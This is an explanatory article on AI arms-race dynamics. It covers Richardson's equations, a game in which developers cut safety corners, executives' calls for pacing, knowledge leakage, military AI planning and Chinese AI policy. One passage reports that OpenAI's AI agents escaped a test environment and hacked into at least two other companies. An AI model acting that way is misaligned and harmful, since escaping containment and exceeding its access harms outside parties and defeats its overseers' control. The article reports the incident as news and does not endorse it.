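# Arms-race dynamics in AI development and the effect of publishing capability comparisons

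## What an AI race is, and the two questions about it

An AI race is a competition in which developers of artificial intelligence, or the governments behind them, hurry because they believe a rival may get ahead. The term covers two overlapping contests: companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, while the United States and China compete for economic and military advantage, mostly through their companies. The leading American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* lists Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as Chinese companies whose models have challenged American ones. Much of the writing on AI races concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as a person. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025),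 in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, discuss both states and firms as racers, though without one agreed definition of "race".

American officials often describe AI development as a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recounts. The White House titled its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race", and in September 2026 President Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The usual argument is that a rival is close behind, so slowing down is too risky. That argument depends on a claim about what makes developers hurry and an estimate of how close the rival is. It therefore raises two questions. The first is whether rivals' capabilities determine how fast developers and states build, or whether they would build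 about as fast without rivals. The second is whether publishing capability comparisons makes AI development safer or only faster.

### Arms races and ordinary competition

Scholars of war use "arms race" more narrowly than politicians do. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Smith (2020) defines arms races as enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers that lead both to acquire military capability competitively. In a 1979 article, Michael Wallace required that military spending grow abnormally fast on both sides at once, because of the rivalry rather than domestic forces. He put ordinary growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, which can reach 20 or 25. He also required that the two countries be of roughly comparable strength and that their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.

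Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied this test to military AI and concluded that spending on it is too low to qualify. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent. Wallace's test concerns abnormal growth, though, and a small budget can still grow abnormally fast. But most of the money in AI is private, and most of that does not buy weapons. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object to the "race" half of the metaphor. They point out that AI has no finish line after which one side has won, unlike the space race, which had a flag on the Moon.

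Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The others then respond, and everyone may end up worse off. This can happen at any level of spending, but it requires the sides to respond to each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) questions whether the competition is reciprocal or just parallel modernisation. For the question of pace, then, Wallace's definition is useful for what it says about causes, which applies to companies as well as armies.

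### Developers, safety and hidden models

A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The *capability gap* between two developers or countries is the difference in their measured capability, which analysts often express in months.

Every frontier developer faces a *safety-performance trade-off* because it must divide its effort between winning the race and avoiding a disaster. A team that spends a month looking for dangerous behaviour in a model can't spend that month improving the model. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment (AI whose goals do not quite match people's). In formal models of races, two quantities describe how hard this choice is. *Decisiveness* is how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. *Enmity*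 is how much a developer loses when a rival wins safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

Developers in a hurry can cut corners on safety even when they have no rival, so corner-cutting alone is not evidence of a race. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

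Outsiders see only some of a frontier developer's models. Customers can use a *released* model, while an *internal* model is one the developer has trained, and perhaps used for its own research, but not released. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording is consistent with an internal model having reached the threshold earlier.

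The difference matters for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical study of competing AI firms, assumes that rivals cannot see a firm's internal capability until some time has passed. The time between a developer's change of pace and its rivals' learning of it is the *detection lag*. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rivals respond, and makes it more tempting to break a deal to go slowly.

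### Whether rivals set the pace

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model of an arms race has two of them:

x′ = ky − ax + g

y′ = lx − by + h

The variables x and y are the two sides' levels of armament, and x′ and y′ are their rates of change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side builds in response to the other's level. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly cost slows each side's buildup, an effect that grows with what the side already has. The constants g and h represent the pressures on each side to build regardless of the other's level.

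Richardson meant g and h as grievances. *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability* (Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova, 2025) describes them as ill will or distrust that would persist even if arms spending fell to zero. For AI, they can be read more broadly as a developer's or a state's *own needs*, the reasons to build that would remain if the rival vanished, such as customer demand, profit, military tasks or domestic politics. The terms ky and lx then represent *action and reaction*, building because of what the other side has or will have. The levels x and y might be spending on computing, or the capability of the best model. In these terms, the question of pace is how large k and l are compared with a and b.

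Why compared with a and b? At rest, x′ and y′ are both zero, and solving the two equations gives the resting levels:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

The levels settle there if ab is greater than kl, meaning that cost restrains the two sides more than their reactions to each other drive them. An example with identical sides, where a = b = 1, g = h = 1 and both start from zero, shows how sharply the outcome depends on this condition.

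| Reaction (k = l) | Level after 1 unit of time | Level after 10 units | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 6.32 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 17.18 | none: growth without limit |

If neither side reacts to the other, each settles at 1, the amount it needs for itself. With k = l = 0.5, each side builds 1 for itself, then 0.5 in response to the rival's 1, then 0.25 in response to the rival's 0.5, and so on, for a total of 2. With k = l = 0.9, the total is 10. Once kl exceeds ab, each round of responses is larger than the last and the total grows without limit.

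In this example, reaction multiplies own needs, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the 10 belongs to each. Removing the reaction lowers the level from 10 to 1, while removing the own needs lowers it to 0. The cases also look alike early on. After one unit of time, the calmest pair is at 0.63 and the runaway pair is at 1.05, so an observer with imprecise measurements could easily confuse them.

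The size of k and l also decides what one side achieves by slowing down alone. Suppose one side halves its resting level and holds it there. Where k = l = 0.9, the rival comes down from 10 to 5.5. Where k = l = 0.5, it comes down from 2 to 1.5, and where there is no reaction it does not move. (This takes for granted that a rival relaxes when the pressure eases. A company that saw a chance to overtake would do the opposite, and Richardson's equations leave that out.)

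Richardson also considered sides that respond to the *gap* between them instead of the rival's level, which replaces ky with K(y − x). The side that is behind speeds up, and the leader eases off. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that this version is always stable, and Richardson judged it inadequate on its own because arms races do happen. It is still relevant to AI, where much of the discussion is about who is ahead and by how much. Two equal sides that respond only to the gap do not push each other up, because the gap is zero. In the example, both settle at 1, however large K is.

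### Why growth on both sides proves little

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War, when the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances were equally reactive and equally burdened, which let him add his equations together. The combined equation predicts that yearly growth in the total budget, plotted against the total, falls on a straight line with slope k − a. His four points lay very close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 a year. On this estimate, reaction far outweighed cost, and the two alliances were in a runaway race.

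The fit is impressive, but the line runs through only four points, and quite different models can predict the same data, which Smith calls the *identification problem*. Accelerating growth on both sides may come from each country reacting to the other, but it may equally come from processes inside each country, such as a military industry that lobbies for ever more orders, or from both countries responding to a third.

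In the worked example, the strongly reacting pair have k = l = 0.9 and own needs fixed at 1, and their levels climb from zero toward 10. Another pair could ignore each other but have own needs that rise together from 1 toward 10 along the curve 10 − 9e^(−0.1t), where t is time. Their levels would follow exactly the same path. An observer who saw only the levels could not tell which pair was racing, however long or precise the record.

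Many shared influences could raise AI developers' own needs at the same time. Chips get cheaper for all of them, a published method helps all of them, and investors' enthusiasm reaches most of them in the same year. In November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, and Google had released Gemini 4 Neon by the next day. Training a frontier model takes months, so Google had certainly decided to build Neon before it saw how Astra performed, though it may have chosen the release day in reaction to Astra.

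A change that affects only one side can separate the two explanations. If one side's own need doubles from 1 to 2 for reasons unrelated to the other, the other side's arms level stays at 1 where k = l = 0, but rises from 2 to 2.67 where k = l = 0.5. Such clean cases are rare, and Smith reports that most surveys of the research on military arms races find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's kind. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both became nuclear powers. Part of the problem is that the model doesn't specify which measure of arms to use, which time lag to assume, or which other causes to allow for, so a determined researcher can keep adjusting it until it fits.

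Richardson leaned toward reaction as the explanation. He thought that much of what people blame on a rival's aggressive intentions (g or h) is defensiveness (k or l). This was a guess about Europe in 1914, and applying it to AI companies with paying customers requires separate evidence.

### Whether publishing comparisons helps or harms

A *published capability comparison* is any public statement of how capable one developer's or country's AI is relative to another's. Such comparisons matter in Richardson's equations because each side reacts to what it believes its rival's level is, which may differ from the true level. Suppose, in the worked example, that each side overestimates the other by 20 percent. A reaction of 0.5 then works like 0.6, and the resting level rises from 2 to 2.5. A reaction of 0.9 works like 1.08, and a race that would have levelled off at 10 never levels off. An accurate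 comparison, if both sides trusted it, would restore the resting levels of 2 and 10. But if each side underestimates the other by 20 percent, a reaction of 0.9 gives a resting level of about 3.6, and the same accurate comparison would raise it to 10. An accurate comparison can therefore either restrain a race or intensify it, depending on whether the two sides had been overestimating or underestimating each other.

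If k and l are near zero, none of this matters for the pace, and publication has to be judged by its other effects. A comparison can show regulators and the public which models need the most care, and it can also help sell models. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* advertises the model's third place on one outside index and second place on another. A ranking that wins customers adds to a developer's own needs, whether or not anyone fears a rival.

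In essays in the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the main danger of an AI race. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks it is a long period in which states do not know what their rivals have and may miscalculate, so a faster but more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the danger is speed, because rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. A capability comparison that reduces uncertainty but also speeds up the race would therefore do good on Kreps's account and harm on Brundage's.

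Comparisons come in several kinds:

- Single tests, each a set of tasks in one field. On the coding test FrontierSWE v2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.5, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.
- Composite indexes, which give each model one score computed from its results on many tests. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes one; Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is another.
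- User-vote leaderboards, which rank models by the answers that people prefer. The company Arena runs the best-known one.
- Government evaluations, in which a public body tests models itself. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release.
- Companies' disclosures of internal measurements. OpenAI reported gains for GPT-6.2 Astra on its own private test of professional work, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes. A more technical example is *pretraining loss* (also called log-perplexity), a measure of how badly a base model predicts text or code that its developer held back from training; lower is better.

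### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tops the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second and Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Rankings vary by benchmark, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They also depend on settings. When Fable 5.2 runs below maximum effort, it only ties for first on the Artificial Analysis index, as thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In late October, the best Chinese model on that index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader at the time. Models rarely stay in first place for long. OpenAI's GPT-4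 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the longest lead since then was a little over three months.

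## The view that rivals' capabilities set the pace

The longest recent lead is a little over three months, so a company that paused for three months could expect to resume in second or third place. The people who run AI companies often say that they would like to go slower but would lose too much ground to their rivals. If they are right, most of the hurry comes from companies reacting to one another, and it would ease if the rivals slowed down together.

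### What the developers say

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shared a stage in Davos. Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away, while Amodei thought one or two years might be enough. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said a "slightly slower pace" might help society get this right, but would require coordination. Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines." The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei he could just slow down. He answered that he couldn't, because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. If America stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

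Minton Beddoes closed by suggesting that everyone should hope for slower progress, and one of the two men said, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." (The Forum's machine-made transcript attributes this to Hassabis, but Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* attributes it to Amodei.) *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) recounts a separate appearance in which Hassabis went further. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join, and he said, "I think so."

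Employees of AI companies made the same claim in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. Nolan (2026) reported on it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories expected AI to speed up AI research, and wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

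The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one early count, signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore better evidence of what some senior researchers believe than of opinion across the companies. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said in his own statement that competition rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk.

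In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, because he believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that he was not implying that greatly accelerating such research was the right thing for the research community to do collectively.

Two days later, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He had thought Anthropic was the more cautious of the two, but now accused both of "gambling with our lives", according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

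In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower capability gains and warned that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom. He proposed three steps but committed Anthropic to taking only one alone, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Common limits on the rate of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

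### How a rival's progress changes the incentives

For a company, the simplest mechanism is profit. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's. Developing the technology further also risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of work would raise all of a firm's later profits by 3 percent but carry a 2 percent chance of disaster. On average the firm gains by continuing, and it will continue whatever its rival does.

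Once the risk outweighs the gain, each firm would like to stop, but only if the other stops too. In this model, the risk of disaster depends on the most advanced technology that anyone has built, so a firm that stops alone is still exposed to the risk its rival creates and also loses business to that rival.

The same model also limits how much rivalry can explain. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the two develop AI at least as far as a firm whose rival never started, but little further in several forms of competition that Fudenberg and Koh analyzed. Even a firm that fears disaster may therefore go much of that distance for its own profit. The model describes only how far firms go, since it assumes they develop at a fixed speed.

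Companies also want influence. Pachocki recalls that OpenAI sought far more computing power from about 2017 because it believed that only a company at the frontier could influence the effects of AGI. Amodei argues that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. This concern about who builds AI is a form of enmity. It gives even cautious companies a reason to stay ahead of their rivals, and that reason grows stronger the less they trust those rivals and the more they think depends on who builds powerful AI.

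For governments, the mechanism is the security dilemma, in which one side's defence looks like a threat to the other. Cybersecurity is a good example. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. But he also says models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. Suppose the United States trains a model to find and repair flaws in its own power grid. Chinese officials see that it could also find flaws in theirs, and they can't be sure how the Americans will use it. So they train one too, also for defence, which gives American officials a new reason to worry, and this can continue even if neither government wants an attack.

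*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that two features of AI make the dilemma worse. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge what the other has. And if AI began to improve itself quickly, one country might gain a decisive advantage before the other could respond. Some analysts worry that AI could learn to find an enemy's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence at these tasks, but states may act on the fear whether or not it is justified.

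Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the government's version of this argument in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* disputes part of the premise, arguing that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, American officials would be reacting to something they expect China to do, and their reaction might help to bring it about.

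### A game of cutting corners

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the developers' predicament as a game. Two developers race over a series of rounds, choosing SAFE or UNSAFE in each. SAFE means taking precautions, which cost c and limit the developer's speed to 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and allows a higher speed, s. In each round the developers share a market benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish the race also wins a large prize. But an unsafe developer has probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

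The payoffs are easiest to see in a single round without the final prize, using the simplified matrix from the team's later paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020). In this example, the market benefit is 4, the safety cost is 1, the unsafe speed is 1.5 and the chance of disaster is 55 percent. Each cell gives the payoff to the developer whose choice is on the left.

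| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **UNSAFE** | (1 − p) × sb/(s + 1) = 1.08 | (1 − p) × b/2 = 0.9 |

Two safe developers split the market and pay for their precautions, which leaves each with 1. If one cuts corners, it takes 2.4 of the 4 because it is faster. It keeps this only 45 percent of the time, but its average of 1.08 is still more than 1. Its safe rival is left with 0.6, and could raise that to 0.9 by cutting corners too. Each developer therefore does better with UNSAFE whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.9 when they could have had 1 by staying safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both Transformer and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) use that term for the AI companies' situation.

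Without a rival, a developer in the same market would keep the whole benefit. It would get 3 by playing SAFE and an average of 1.8 by playing UNSAFE, so it would take the precautions, as it would at any risk above 25 percent. With a rival, it would skip them until the risk was more than twice that high.

If the risk rises to 60 percent, cutting corners against a safe rival brings in only 0.96, and the temptation is gone. Against an unsafe rival it still pays, at 0.8 to 0.6. The best choice now depends on what the other developer will do, as it does for Fudenberg and Koh's firms once the risk is high. The full range looks like this:

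| Chance of disaster | Best reply to a safe rival | Best reply to an unsafe rival | Outcome both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | both UNSAFE |
| 50% to 58% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | both SAFE |
| 58% to 70% | SAFE | UNSAFE | both SAFE |
| Above 70% | SAFE | SAFE | both SAFE |

Only the second row is a prisoner's dilemma. There, even a developer that completely trusts its rival will cut corners, so the two need an enforceable agreement. In the third row, strong trust would be enough. At a 60 percent risk, a developer should play SAFE only if it is at least 83 percent sure that its rival will. Hassabis's "I think so" fits either row. Amodei's insistence on an enforceable agreement fits the second better, although it would also make sense for someone who thought the third row applied but trusted China very little.

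The final prize makes the problem worse. With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, winning is worth 100 a round, far more than the market benefit of 4. Han and colleagues define a "dilemma zone" in which everyone would be better off safe, but unsafe play spreads because developers copy whoever is doing best. In a large population, unsafe play spreads when a developer would do better with UNSAFE against a rival equally likely to play SAFE or UNSAFE. By that test, the dilemma zone runs from 50 to 64 percent in the single round and from 33 to 78 percent with the large prize.

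A developer could play SAFE first and then copy its rival's last move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games. This helped in the team's simulations of very long races, where the prize is so distant that each round's earnings matter more. It doesn't help in a short race, where an unsafe rival gets ahead at the start and takes the prize. Believing that AGI is near could therefore make developers less careful even if their rivals hadn't changed.

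### How far to trust the numbers

A 55 percent chance of disaster is much higher than most developers would admit to. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. If p is 10 percent in the game as it stands, two developers get 1.8 each if both are unsafe and 1 each if both are safe, so both would rather rush.

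But the game assumes that a disaster merely leaves the unsafe developer with nothing, which fits a bankruptcy but not a catastrophe. If the developer instead loses 10 in a disaster, then at a 10 percent risk, cutting corners yields 1.16 against a safe rival and 0.8 against an unsafe one. Playing SAFE still yields 1 and 0.6, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. The severity of a disaster therefore matters as well as its likelihood, and two developers who agree about the odds may still be playing different games if they disagree about the severity.

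"Both prefer" also refers only to the two developers. In the first row of the table, they are happy to run the risk together, but people outside the race who would suffer from a disaster might not be. Fixing the race would not protect those people. Protecting them would take rules that make developers count other people's losses.

### Whether this is a convenient excuse

Anyone who profits from moving fast has a reason to say that rivals leave them no choice. Minton Beddoes hinted at this in Davos when she closed the session by telling the two men that they could do something about the pace themselves. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, argued more bluntly that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.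 Anthropic's motives have also drawn suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company called for an industry-wide slowdown in June, only days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion.

A company can slow down alone. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

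Defenders of the view can reply that a short pause delays a company by a few weeks, while a long one might lose it the lead. They claim that no company can risk the long one. They can also point out that the developers in the race game care only about their own payoffs and still end up with 0.9 when they could have had 1. Altman may want to sell more subscriptions and still be right that a lasting slowdown by OpenAI would mostly benefit its competitors.

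Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support, and The Business Times notes that antitrust enforcers might not allow a joint slowdown. This makes it more reasonable for American companies to ask Washington for help, even if they only want to slow down among themselves.

This reply counts against the charge that the dilemma is invented, but it is weaker evidence that particular companies are sincere. A company can call for rules without committing itself to anything, and one near the front may welcome rules that hold its challengers back. A better test of sincerity is whether a company supports measures that would bind it along with everyone else and let outsiders check. Anthropic's offer to let evaluators in partly meets that test, because it takes effect without waiting for rivals. OpenAI's lobbying against audits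 fails it, although Altman has since promised to admit evaluators too, and the company says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

Even a sincere executive could be wrong about what sets the company's pace. No one at Anthropic or OpenAI has seen how fast their company would build without the other. The race game can't settle this because it fixes the size of the market. A lone developer in the game earns 4 a round however slowly it works, so it has no reason to hurry. Real customers pay more for better models. Amodei told the Davos audience that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million in 2023 to about $10 billion in 2025, and that more capable models bring in more revenue. That prospect would give a company a strong reason to build quickly even without rivals.

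## The view that developers and states follow their own needs

Developers and states would have reasons to build AI even without rivals. Companies have paying customers, governments want economic growth, and armies have more work than staff. Many people who object to the word "race" think that such reasons explain most of what developers and states do. Some also argue that racing is foolish, which is a different claim, because companies and governments can race even when they shouldn't.

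### Customers and investors

According to the commercial explanation, investors pay for computers because they expect better models to earn more, and a company keeps adding computing power until the extra power would cost more than it earns, whatever its competitors do.

Chinese companies' finances give this account some support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had raised, including from its stock market listing, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. If American models set Chinese companies' budgets, the two figures would probably be closer. The money and chips that each company can get seem to matter more. But a company that can't afford to match its rival may still be trying to.

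A bigger problem for the commercial account is that customers can leave. Suppose a market pays 100 for today's models and would pay 130 for a better one. A company with no rival gains 30 by building the better model. If two companies share the market equally, each starts with 50, and what it gains by building depends on how readily customers switch. Leaving aside the cost of building and any price war, the gains are:

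| | No rival | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers switch to the better model | 30 | 80 | 65 |
| One customer in five switches | 30 | 28 | 25 |

Rivalry more than doubles the reward for building in the first row but slightly lowers it in the second, where the company might as well ignore its competitor. Customer demand can therefore be a company's own need or a way for a rival's progress to affect its budget. The same is true of investors, who can also compare models before deciding where to put their money.

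Arbel and Tokson report a common industry view that users increasingly treat models as interchangeable and switch for cost or convenience. They use this to argue that no company can count on lasting dominance, which seems right. But easy switching also pushes companies toward the first row, where each has the most reason to respond to the other. How far it pushes them depends on how many users want the most capable model rather than a cheap or fast one.

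### No finish line, and a lead that leaks

Arbel and Tokson argue that because the AI race has no finish line, a country could make a military lead in AI permanent only by conquering its competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. Otherwise the competitor catches up, often with the leader's unintended help.

Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, so they could focus their effort on it. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. Other knowledge spreads through publication. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Knowledge also spreads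 through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has described distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax that used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Leakage can keep a leader from extending its lead by speeding up. Suppose a follower makes no discoveries of its own but closes a quarter of the gap each month by copying. The gap grows until that quarter equals the leader's monthly progress, so it settles at four months' worth of progress. If the leader then doubles its speed, its lead in time settles at four months again, and the follower also ends up improving twice as fast.

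The lead in capability has doubled, however, because four months at the new speed brings twice as much progress. People who favour racing can argue that the lead in capability is the one that matters. Many of them expect AI to give whoever controls it what *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. If some level of capability does give that advantage, whoever reaches it four months before the others might have enough time to use it. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI could produce a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up.

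People who hold this view also accept that some leads last. A few countries and companies have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced machines for printing chips, because those leads depend on factories, capital and skills that nobody can get from a paper. An AI lead that depends on chips should last longer than one that depends on an idea.

None of this shows that rivals ignore each other. In the case of o1 and R1, a competitor's capability changed what other developers did within months. Leakage is a good argument against racing for a permanent lead, but it is also one of the ways that one rival's actions prompt another's reaction.

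### Armies with work to do

The best-known argument against calling military AI competition an "arms race" is Scharre's, that spending is too low to meet Wallace's definition. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he adds that a state modernising its forces with a new technology is not necessarily in an arms race, even if it has a particular competitor in mind. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre called the present contest between America and China an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the organisation that is better at using AI.

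The best reply is based on the growth of spending rather than its size. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, evidently on a narrower count than the $5 billion estimate for 2020. That is about 31 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, faster than the 20 to 25 percent that Wallace saw in severe arms races. The increase still doesn't pass his test, because AI is only a small part of military spending and the figures cover only one side. The figures also don't show why the budget grew. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they pressed for an increase, and both won large contracts.

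In *threat-based planning*, armed forces decide what to buy by working out what would defeat a particular enemy's current or future forces. In *capabilities-based planning*, they start from the tasks their own forces must be able to carry out against a range of possible opponents. The Pentagon adopted the capabilities-based approach in its 2001 defence review, which put more weight on how an adversary might fight than on who it might be.

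An air force might record 1,000 hours of drone video a day but have only enough analysts to watch 200. A capabilities-based planner would ask for software that can handle the other 800 hours, whether or not a rival bought similar software. A threat-based planner would buy enough to find targets faster than the rival, so each improvement by the rival would raise the requirement.

Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI programme, began with a similar problem. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set it up by memo in April 2017, and its first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. Islamic State had no AI programme for the Pentagon to match, so the stated requirement looks like a real need.

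But Work opened the same memo by arguing that the department must use AI better to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors. A year earlier, in remarks that Scharre quotes, he had asked how America would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make decisions faster than people, even if the decisions are bad. The Pentagon may have chosen what to build first because of the backlog of video, but hurried because it was worried about competitors.

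Capabilities-based planning also can't ignore the opponent entirely, because planners have to decide how well a system must perform. For sorting drone video, that depends mostly on how much video there is. But software that has to outfly or outhack an enemy's software must be better than the enemy's, so planning for it is much the same as threat-based planning.

### What China's plans show

Chinese policy is the strongest evidence that the two countries may want different things. The State Council's AI+ policy of August 2025 set targets for use instead of capability. The targets are more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. According to Transformer, the policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government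 promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a broadly useful system more than one that surpasses people.

These texts show what Chinese officials say they want from AI, but not that officials are indifferent to the most advanced systems. The AI+ policy also calls for more capable underlying models. The State Council's 2017 AI plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and aimed for world leadership by 2030. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

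A government could also race to superintelligence without saying so in its published plans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* allows for this by limiting its judgement of China to the country's behaviour "at any rate in public". But a large secret programme would need many chips, and Transformer found no concerted effort by the Chinese government to centralise control of the country's computing power.

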